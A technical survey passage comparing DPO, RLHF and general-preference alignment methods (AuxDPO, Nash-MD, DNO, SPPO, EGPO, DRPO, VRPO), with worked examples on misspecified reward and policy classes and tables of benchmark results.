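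Gopalan and colleagues tested three models on two benchmarks. MMLU-Pro contains difficult multiple-choice questions, and RewardBench 2 contains prompts with better and worse responses. They trained each model on either 80% of the benchmark or UltraFeedback, then measured how often it gave the better response a higher score than a worse one. The table shows the percentage change in this accuracy relative to the untrained model, first for DPO and then for AuxDPO.

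| Benchmark and training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen3 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, same benchmark | 57 → 63 | 40 → 46 | 53 → 62 |
| MMLU-Pro, UltraFeedback | 8 → 14 | 6 → 13 | 11 → 22 |
| RewardBench 2, same benchmark | 56 → 67 | 77 → 86 | 55 → 65 |
| RewardBench 2, UltraFeedback | 14 → 32 | 14 → 43 | −8 → 18 |

AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve settings. The comparison also included IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared error, and DPOP, which penalizes lowering the probability of preferred responses. Of these three methods, only IPO beat AuxDPO, in one setting.

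The gains also appeared in the 8-billion-parameter model's written answers. It answered 25.4% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly before training on UltraFeedback, 27.1% after training with DPO, and 39.3% after training with AuxDPO. With DPO, it did worse than before training in five of the ten subjects reported.

In further tests on the two smaller models, the researchers trained only the last block of the network or a small adapter. AuxDPO's advantage over DPO was significant in these tests, which is consistent with it compensating for a small policy class. But the researchers did not run two-stage RLHF on any of these tasks, so we cannot tell from the results whether AuxDPO approaches the RLHF solution, as the theory predicts. AuxDPO also used about 82 GiB of memory on most of the GPUs, compared with 29 GiB for DPO, which offsets part of the saving that makes DPO attractive.

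### Which class is too small

RLHF avoids the reversal in the three-response example because its reward model is accurate. Shi and colleagues study the case where the reward class may also be too small. They assume that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that comparisons are unlimited and come from the reference policy, and that both methods optimize exactly. They measure performance by J.

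| r* in the reward class? | π* in the policy class? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods reach π* |
| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best policy in the class, and DPO does the same or worse |
| No | Yes | DPO reaches π*, and RLHF does the same or worse |
| No | No, and the reward class equals the implicit rewards | Both find the same policy, and online DPO can do better |
| No | No, and the two classes of rewards differ | Either can do better |

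**Only the policy class is too small.** Shi and colleagues' example amounts to the same one-parameter policy with different rewards: 1 for A and B, and 0 for C. The policy can make C rarer only by favoring A over B or B over A. People are indifferent between A and B, so DPO stays at θ = 0 and keeps giving C a third of the time. At β = 0.1, its J is 0.67. RLHF compares policies by J, so it chooses one that gives A almost every time, which achieves 0.89. The best unrestricted policy would split its answers between A and B and achieve 0.96.

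Online DPO, which draws new comparisons from the current policy during training, does not help in this example. At θ = 0, comparisons of A with C push θ up exactly as much as comparisons of B with C push it down. Shi and colleagues checked this numerically for rewards of 12, 12 and 0, with β = 1 and θ between −2 and 2. Online DPO stayed at the uniform policy, where J is 8, even with a sampling method designed to make it imitate RLHF. The best policy in the class has a J of 9.9.

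**Only the reward class is too small.** Suppose the policy is unrestricted, but the reward model must score C halfway between A and B. If the true rewards of A, B and C are 1, 1 and 0, the best fit gives all three the same score. RLHF then returns the reference policy, whose J is 0.67. DPO doesn't fit a separate reward model, so it reaches π*, whose J is 0.96.

**Both classes are too small.** If the reward class is the set of implicit rewards, both methods fit the same function to the same data. The policy that defines an implicit reward also maximizes J for that reward, so RLHF's second stage returns DPO's policy.

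Online DPO can improve on both. Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 24, 12 and 0, with β = 1 and θ again between −2 and 2. A large θ is best because it favors A, but B almost always beats C, and fitting those comparisons requires a lower θ. With comparisons from the uniform reference policy, the fit stops at about θ = 0.76, where A has a probability of 59% and J is 15.6. Online DPO draws comparisons from the current policy instead, so those between B and C become rarer as θ rises. The fit then continues to θ = 2, where A has a probability of 87% and J is 20.3. Learning from the policy's own choices therefore helps here, although it led the fit away from a good policy in the walking app.

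If the two classes differ, neither RLHF nor DPO is always better. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, the reward class contains a single function, which wrongly favors A over B when both are worth 1. RLHF then achieves a J of 0.73 and DPO 0.67, because the error happens to make C less likely. In another example, a richer reward class makes RLHF worse than DPO, but only by about 0.000005 in J. These examples give little indication of how large the difference usually is.

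### Linear rewards that do not fit

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) derives bounds for linear reward models and log-linear policies. In a log-linear policy, the logarithm of each response's probability is a weighted sum of its features, up to a normalizing constant. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, the bounds are stated in terms of average reward without the KL penalty. Training includes that penalty, so both methods have a bias even under realizability.

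For n comparisons and d features, the sampling error is of order √(d/n) for RLHF and d/(βn) for DPO. With d = 100 and β = 0.1, both errors are 0.1 at 10,000 comparisons. At a million comparisons, the error is 0.01 for RLHF and 0.001 for DPO.

If the true reward is not linear, each bound gains a term that more data cannot reduce. RLHF's extra term is the error of the best linear reward. DPO's is the difference between the optimal KL-penalized policy in the class and the ideal one. If the reward model, the policy and the reference policy all use the same features, DPO's implicit rewards are also linear in those features. The two reward classes are then the same, and with unlimited data both methods find the same policy, so the two terms bound the same loss in different ways.

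### Tests on GPT-2

Shi and colleagues tested their predictions on GPT-2 Large, a 2019 language model with 774 million parameters. They first trained it on 5,000 answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset about safe and harmful responses. They used an existing model that scores harmlessness as the true reward function, so they could measure exactly how well each policy did. They then compared RLHF with online DPO, using 10,000 prompts for training and 2,000 for evaluation, and repeated all runs with three random seeds.

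| Classes | Reward model for RLHF | Policy | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both adequate | The true reward function | All layers trainable | RLHF, clearly so at large reward scales |
| Small policy class | The true reward function | First half of the blocks frozen | RLHF |
| Small reward class | Only the last block and output layer trainable | All layers trainable | Online DPO |
| Both small | Only the last block and output layer trainable | First half of the blocks frozen | Online DPO |

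Both methods should reach π* when the classes are adequate, so the result for that case needs explaining. With the right sampling method, online DPO approximately follows the gradient of J, but the approximation gets worse as reward differences grow. In experiments that multiplied the rewards by 0.4, 1 and 4, RLHF gained an advantage as the scale increased. This advantage comes from how training proceeds rather than from what the classes can represent.

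The other three rows agree with the theory, but they are weak evidence that class size caused the differences. Freezing half the network makes the policy class smaller, but it also changes training. Nobody knows whether the full network could represent π*. In the rows with a small reward class, online DPO got labels from the true reward function on newly sampled responses, while the reward model learned from a fixed dataset, so the reward model's disadvantage may come partly from its data. The answers had at most 256 tokens, the researchers did little tuning, and they replaced the usual reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, with a more stable regression on score differences.

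Shi and colleagues also point to larger studies with compatible results. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), RLHF with a perfect reward signal did better than DPO on Llama models. In the original DPO paper, DPO beat RLHF with a relatively weak reward model. Neither comparison isolates class size, since limited data or training can also make a reward model weak.

### Too little data for the policy

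Shi and colleagues prove a separate result in which both classes are adequate but the data are limited. A language model must write two tokens, or small units of text, one after the other. The part of the reward that depends on the first token uses only k of its d features, and a reward model can exploit this sparsity. The policy, however, must also consider how good the second token is likely to be when it chooses the first, and Shi and colleagues construct the features so that this requirement makes the policy's weights dense.

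The squared error in score differences is then at most of order √(k log d / n) for a reward model fitted with a penalty that favors sparse weights, and at least of order d/n for DPO. If d = 1,000 and k = 5, and we ignore constants, these bounds are 0.06 and 0.10 with 10,000 comparisons. With a million comparisons they are 0.006 and 0.001, so the lower bound for DPO is below the upper bound for the reward model, and the theorem no longer proves a gap. The bounds cross at about 29,000 comparisons. For the loss in J, the guaranteed gap disappears at about 3,000.

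DPO's error also goes to zero with enough data, so this is not misspecification. A developer with few comparisons could still mistake it for the effect of a policy class that is too small. In a test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, a reward model built on GPT-2 Large ranked responses better than DPO's implicit reward as the sample shrank, even though both started from the same network.

### Is a policy harder to represent than a reward?

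Shi and colleagues argue that a policy is more likely to be misspecified than a reward model of the same size. A reward model scores a finished response. A language model has to choose each token before the response is finished, so the optimal policy depends on what is likely to follow. The value of a partial response is

q* = β log E[ exp( r*/β ) ],

where the average is over the ways in which the reference policy might complete it.

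Suppose a good answer scores 1 and a bad one scores 0. The reference policy produces a good answer 10% of the time after one opening and 50% after another. The openings then have values of 0.16 and 0.62 at β = 1, and 0.46 and 0.83 at β = 0.25. The reward model only has to distinguish good answers from bad ones, while the policy has to represent the values of the openings, which depend on β and the reference policy as well as the reward.

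The argument is most convincing for tasks such as mathematics, where checking a solution can be much easier than knowing which first step leads to one. It is weaker for qualities such as politeness, which may already be visible in the opening words. The argument also depends on the form of the model. Shi and colleagues note that if the reward and the policy are both linear in features of the whole response, the same weights are optimal for both, so neither is harder to learn. Real language models do not have this form, because they assign probabilities token by token.

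The argument also doesn't prove that a reward class always contains r* when the policy class contains π*. If a network can represent π*, its implicit reward represents r* up to a constant for each prompt. But computing that reward requires summing log-probability ratios over all the tokens, whereas an ordinary reward model computes one number from its last layer and may not be able to reproduce the sum. Developers often get acceptable results with reward models much smaller than their policies, which supports the claim, though smaller reward models also take less compute to run, which is another reason to use them.

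Even if the claim is right, RLHF gains only part of the difference, because its final policy comes from the same class as DPO's and cannot reach π* either. An accurate reward model helps it choose the best policy the network can represent. The GPT-2 experiments with small classes do not show how often the policy class is the limiting factor in practice, because the researchers decided in advance which layers to freeze.

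## Methods that assume less about preferences

A developer can fit win probabilities directly instead of deriving them from scores. A general preference model takes a prompt and two responses and predicts the probability P(y beats y') that a random rater prefers the first response. Its training uses the same comparisons and logistic loss as a reward model's. Its only built-in restriction is that P(y beats y') and P(y' beats y) add up to 1, so it can match a preference cycle exactly.

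Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, point out a second advantage of preference models. With unlimited data and a rich enough class, the best prediction for each pair is its true win probability, however often labelers compare that pair. They therefore expect that developers can keep a preference model and add data to it as the policy changes, whereas they would need to retrain a reward model. They also warn that an approximate preference model can still depend on the data distribution. If the preference class is misspecified, the best fit within it again changes with how often labelers compare each pair.

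### A mixture that no response beats

A preference model does not determine which response a policy should give. Suppose response A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. If a policy always gives the same response, most raters prefer one of the other two.

Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, propose randomizing. Let M(a, b) be the probability that a beats b minus the probability that b beats a. A von Neumann winner is a set of probabilities w with

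Σ_a w(a) M(a, b) ≥ 0 for every response b.

No response or other mixture of responses beats this mixture more than half the time. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a mixture exists, because both players in this game have the same options, so neither can have an advantage.

When three responses form a cycle, the winner gives each one with probability proportional to the margin between the other two. The margins here are 0.4 for A over B, 0.6 for B over C, and 0.2 for C over A, so the probabilities are 1/2 for A, 1/6 for B, and 1/3 for C. The winner's margin against C, for example, is −0.2 × 1/2 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.

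When each pair is compared equally often, A and B each win 55% of their comparisons and C wins 40%, so a Bradley-Terry fit ranks A and B equal and C last. The von Neumann winner instead gives C twice the probability of B, because only C beats A.

If one response beats every other, the von Neumann winner always gives that response, even when another has a higher Borda count. Duplicating a response also doesn't change how often the von Neumann winner gives the others. If the list contained C twice, B would win 63% of its comparisons and A 50%, so B would move ahead of A in the Borda count. The von Neumann winner would still give A half the time and B a sixth of the time.

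### Agnostic learning from duels

Dudík and colleagues extend the idea to contexts by treating whole policies as the competitors. They start with a class Π of N policies and look for a mixture of them that no policy in Π beats on average over contexts. If the learner compares actions a_t and b_t in round t, its regret is

Reg(T) = max over π in Π of ½ Σ_t [ M_t(π(x_t), a_t) + M_t(π(x_t), b_t) ].

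Their first algorithm, SparringEXP4.P, runs two copies of a variant of EXP4, the algorithm that keeps a weight on every policy. Each copy picks one action, and the copy whose action wins gets a reward of 1 while the other gets −1. Each copy's regret guarantee limits how much more reward any policy could have earned against the other copy's actions than the copy itself earned. Adding the two guarantees cancels the copies' own rewards, which sum to zero in every round. Regret is therefore of order √(KT log(N/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ, even if an adversary chooses the contexts and preferences. With three actions, a million policies, a million rounds and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.007 per round, ignoring constants.

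The algorithm needs no scores, transitivity or function class for preferences, but it takes time and memory proportional to N. Two other algorithms, SparringFPL and ProjectedGD, search Π through a classification oracle instead. They first compare random pairs of actions. In each round, they multiply the observed outcome by K² and assign zero to the pairs they did not compare. This gives unbiased estimates of all the margins, as inverse propensity scoring does for rewards. They then compute an approximate von Neumann winner and use it for the remaining rounds.

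Their regret is of order K^(2/3) T^(2/3) log(N/δ)^(1/3), or about 0.05 per round in the example. Ignoring constants, they need about 1.5 billion and 0.8 billion oracle calls respectively, even though the number of calls grows only polynomially.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues apply the same goal to language models. They fit a preference model, then look for the Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies, each scored by its win rate under that model. Without a KL penalty, the equilibrium policy is a von Neumann winner. With the penalty, each player maximizes its win rate minus β times its KL divergence from the reference policy, and the equilibrium is unique. For the cycle above, with a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, the equilibrium policy chooses A 48% of the time, B 28% and C 24%.

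Training against the current policy alone can go in circles, because C beats A, B beats C, and A beats B again. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, uses a more stable opponent:

1. It mixes the current policy π_t with the reference policy. The opponent's probabilities are proportional to π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ), where η is a step size.
2. It computes each response's win rate against this opponent.
3. It multiplies the opponent's probability for each response by exp(η × win rate) and rescales, which gives the next policy.

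With suitable step sizes, the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the policy after T updates is at most 8/(β²(T+1)). At β = 0.1, guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.01 takes about 80,000 updates. This bound assumes exact win rates and a separate adjustable probability for every response.

The language-model version replaces the exact update with policy gradients. Munos and colleagues tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, with PaLM 2 Large as the judge. A model trained against an opponent that put a weight of 0.125 on the reference policy won 60% of comparisons with an RLHF model and 59% with a model trained by pure self-play. They caution that this is not a fair test of Nash learning against RLHF, because the preference model and the reward model may differ in quality.

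Cycles may not explain the differences either. A model trained only to beat the starting policy beat it 94% of the time, while the RLHF model beat it 99% of the time. Since the first model did worse at the objective it was trained on, training difficulties or errors in the preference model must account for some of the gap.

Munos and colleagues also argue that the equilibrium reflects diverse preferences better. In their example, three groups of raters, almost equal in size, have preferences that together form a cycle. A small change in the size of one group can switch an unpenalized reward maximizer from always giving one response to always giving another, while the equilibrium stays near one third each. But this stability depends on the cycle. With only two responses, the unpenalized equilibrium also switches completely when a 49% minority becomes a 51% majority.

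### Self-play with DPO updates

Rosset and colleagues introduced Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) in 2024. In theory, each round scores a response by its win rate against the current policy and trains the next policy on those scores. The scores change from round to round as the opponent changes, so they can handle cycles. The practical version works differently:

1. It samples several responses per prompt from the current policy and adds one from a stronger teacher model.
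2. An annotator model rates every response against a rubric.
3. It keeps pairs whose ratings differ by a large enough margin and mixes in some pairs from earlier rounds.
4. It runs DPO on these pairs with the current policy as the reference.

Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, reimplemented this version and ran three rounds on two models. They measured length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0. The win rate rose from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B. When open-weight models replaced GPT-4o as the annotator, the gains were 62% and 82% as large. In separate tests, removing the teacher's responses, dropping the earlier pairs, and keeping only pairs that the teacher won each lowered the win rate by 6 to 10 percentage points.

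Each result comes from a single run, and GPT-4o served as both teacher and judge. Tsai and colleagues cite evidence that judges favor models trained on the judges' own outputs. The annotator also rates each response with a single number, so the practical method relies on a score that the theory avoids, and the results provide little evidence about cyclic preferences.

*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) did use a pairwise preference model, with only 0.4 billion parameters. Its method, SPPO, reached length-adjusted win rates of 28.5% with Mistral 7B and 38.8% with Llama 3 8B. These win rates are against GPT-4 Turbo, so they are not comparable with the DNO results.

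In theory, only the average of all past policies approaches the equilibrium in DNO and SPPO, and using that average would mean storing every version of the network. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) gives a method whose final policy converges. The method takes a trial step, measures win rates against the trial policy, then returns to the starting point and uses those win rates to take the real step. After T updates, the policy's distance from the KL-penalized equilibrium has shrunk in proportion to (1 − ηβ)^T. At ηβ = 0.01, a thousand updates reduce it by a factor of about 20,000. Noisy win rates leave a constant error but do not slow convergence.

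### What these methods still need

These methods move the realizability assumption from the reward class to the preference class. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that Munos and colleagues take the preference model as known, while a 2024 analysis by Ye and colleagues assumes that it belongs to a finite function class. A preference network can also be too small to represent the true preferences. Pooling raters still loses the strength of their preferences. In the earlier example where a minority of raters strongly prefers a, the von Neumann winner always gives b, although a is better on average. Nash learning's distortion bound limits this kind of loss but does not remove it.

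The data must also cover pairs of responses. Suppose two policies each concentrate on a different tenth of the responses in the data. Only 2% of independently drawn pairs then compare one policy's responses with the other's. If the preference model's root-mean-square error over all pairs is 0.02, all of that error could fall on those 2%, and the estimated win rate between the policies could be off by as much as 0.14. If each pair's error were the difference of two single-response errors, as with score differences in a reward model, the estimate could be off by at most about 0.06. Assuming that each response has a score lets a learner combine information from different comparisons, and a general preference model loses this advantage.

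The learner must then solve the game using only the policies in its class. The earlier one-parameter policy gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. For the cycle with margins of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, no other θ beats θ = log 3, which gives A 69% of the time, B 8% and C 23%. But a policy that always gives C would beat it 55% of the time. The class does not contain the von Neumann winner, so the learner cannot choose it even with perfect knowledge of the preferences.

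### Losing a single ranking

With a reward model, a developer can generate 64 answers, score each one once, and return the best. Without scores, comparing every pair takes 2,016 evaluations, and there may still be no answer that beats all the others.

Randomizing solves this only on average. When the von Neumann winner for the earlier cycle returns A, 60% of raters would still prefer C. A user who asks twice may get different answers, neither of which the developer can defend as the best. For safety decisions, a developer may want a fixed rule instead of one that picks each option some of the time.

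Progress is also harder to measure when preferences are cyclic, because each version can beat the one before it while the latest loses to the first. This cannot happen when preferences follow a score, because improvements over successive versions add up.

### Doubly robust preference optimization

Some methods keep a simpler goal and make the estimates less dependent on one model. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, estimate how often a policy π beats the reference policy. Each comparison contains two independent responses Y₁ and Y₂ from π_ref, and a label Z that equals 1 if Y₁ wins and 0 otherwise. Their method combines two standard estimators:

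- The direct estimator uses a fitted preference model ĝ. It draws responses y from π and averages ½[ ĝ(y, Y₁) + ĝ(y, Y₂) ].
- The importance sampling estimator uses the observed labels. It averages ½[ w(Y₁) Z + w(Y₂)(1 − Z) ], where w(y) is π(y|x) divided by the estimated reference probability.

The doubly robust estimator adds a correction to the direct one:

direct estimate + average of ½ [ w(Y₁) − w(Y₂) ] · [ Z − ĝ(Y₁, Y₂) ]

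If ĝ is correct, the second bracket averages to zero even when the weights are wrong. If the weights are correct, the correction removes the average error of ĝ.

Suppose the reference policy gives A and B half the time each, A beats B 80% of the time, and π always gives A. If a comparison of A with itself counts as half a win, π beats the reference policy 65% of the time. With unlimited data, the three estimators give the following results.

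| Modeled chance that A beats B (truth 0.8) | Modeled share of A in the reference policy (truth 0.5) | Direct | Importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.675 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 1.63 | 0.80 |

When both models are wrong, the doubly robust estimate's error is at most on the order of the product of the two models' errors. That helps in the third row, where the doubly robust estimate is off by 0.025 and the direct one by 0.10. In the last row, the reference model is so wrong that the correction overshoots and makes the doubly robust estimate worse than the direct one.

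To train a policy, DRPO (doubly robust preference optimization) maximizes this estimate minus a KL penalty. Its performance gap, relative to the best win rate against π_ref in the policy class, is of order

β + √(v/n) + v/n + (error of the reference model) × (error of ĝ),

where v measures the complexity of the policy class. If the two errors are 0.2 and 0.1, their product is only 0.02. The theorem requires bounded density ratios for every policy in the class, which is global coverage, and β must go to zero for the gap to disappear.

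DRPO estimates its target consistently under weaker assumptions, but the target is a win rate against a fixed opponent, π_ref, not an equilibrium. This win rate is a Borda count, and an unrestricted Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses in the same order. With rich model classes, plentiful data and β close to zero, both methods therefore favor the same response to each prompt, even when another response beats every alternative.

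Xu and colleagues tested the estimator on generated movie reviews, where they knew the true win rate was 0.681. Over 500 simulations, the error became small with enough data if either model was correct. With both wrong, it stayed much larger and barely improved beyond 800 comparisons. (Their wrong preference model returned random numbers, which is a severe test.)

On Reddit summaries, DRPO won between 57.5% and 98.5% of comparisons with seven variants of DPO, as judged by GPT-4o. For dialogue, the models were trained on HH-RLHF and tested on AlpacaEval. DRPO's length-adjusted win rate against the starting policy was 86.4%, below the 92.2% of Dr. DPO, a DPO variant designed for noisy labels.

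### Reducing variance with an auxiliary model

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, keep the usual reward model or DPO policy and change only how they fit it. Their method, VRPO, first trains a more flexible auxiliary preference model. It then fits the main model with a loss made of three parts:

1. the ordinary loss on the human labels;
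2. minus the loss that the auxiliary model predicts for the same pairs;
3. plus the loss that the auxiliary model predicts for new pairs drawn from the reference policy.

If the reference policy is correct, the last two parts cancel on average, even when the auxiliary model is wrong. The fit then converges to the same projection as before but fluctuates less around it.

An accurate auxiliary model can reduce variance by correcting the mix of pairs in the sample. The sample may by chance contain too many comparisons of one pair, and the model can replace that mix with the reference policy's own. Ye and colleagues find no asymptotic reduction in variance under realizability, where the mix does not matter.

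The VRPO theorem splits the loss in reward into the loss at the projection, a variance term and a small remainder. VRPO reduces only the variance term, so it does not remove misspecification. In the 0.7 cycle, the main model would still converge to equal scores. The auxiliary model also has to be reasonably accurate, because its error can offset the reduction in variance.

VRPO is doubly robust only if the main model is correctly specified. If the reference policy is wrong but the auxiliary model is right, the fit approaches the projection for the wrong distribution of pairs, which is harmless only under realizability. If both are wrong, errors in the auxiliary model's preferences no longer cancel.

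In a simulation with movie reviews and a maximum reward of 1, VRPO earned about 0.95 with both models correct, between 0.8 and 0.95 with one correct, and less than 0.8 with neither correct. On HH-RLHF, a GPT judge preferred its answers to those of eight other methods in 53% to 98% of comparisons, depending on the method and the sampling temperature. It won 78% to 81% of comparisons against DPO and at least 81% against a version of DPO with the same hinge loss, so the choice of loss does not explain the gain. The advantage was smaller on Reddit summaries, where the reference model had not generated the data.

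### Assumptions, guarantees and costs

Like AuxDPO, which adds corrections for a small policy class, each method in the table relaxes only some of the assumptions behind RLHF.

| Method | What it assumes | What it guarantees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| General preference model | The class contains the true win probabilities | Correct probabilities for pairs that the data cover | Provides no ranking, so the developer must still choose a policy |
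| SparringEXP4.P | A finite policy class | Regret of order √(KT log(N/δ)) against that class | Time and memory proportional to N |
| SparringFPL and ProjectedGD | A finite policy class, a fixed distribution and a classification oracle | Regret of order T^(2/3) against that class | About T^(4/3) oracle calls |
| Nash-MD | Exact win rates and unrestricted policies | Final policy approaches the KL-penalized equilibrium at rate 1/T | New samples from the policy and its opponent at every update |
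| EGPO | Win rates with well-behaved noise and unrestricted policies | Exponential convergence of the final policy, up to noise | Two steps per update |
| DNO | A policy class that contains each round's target, and good coverage | Average policy approaches the equilibrium, in the theoretical version only | New samples and ratings every round |
| DRPO | A correct preference model or reference policy, and global coverage | Approaches the best win rate against π_ref in the class as β goes to zero | Two supporting models, and unstable weights if coverage is poor |
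| VRPO | A known reference policy and a fairly accurate auxiliary model | Less variance around the same projection | An auxiliary model and extra samples |
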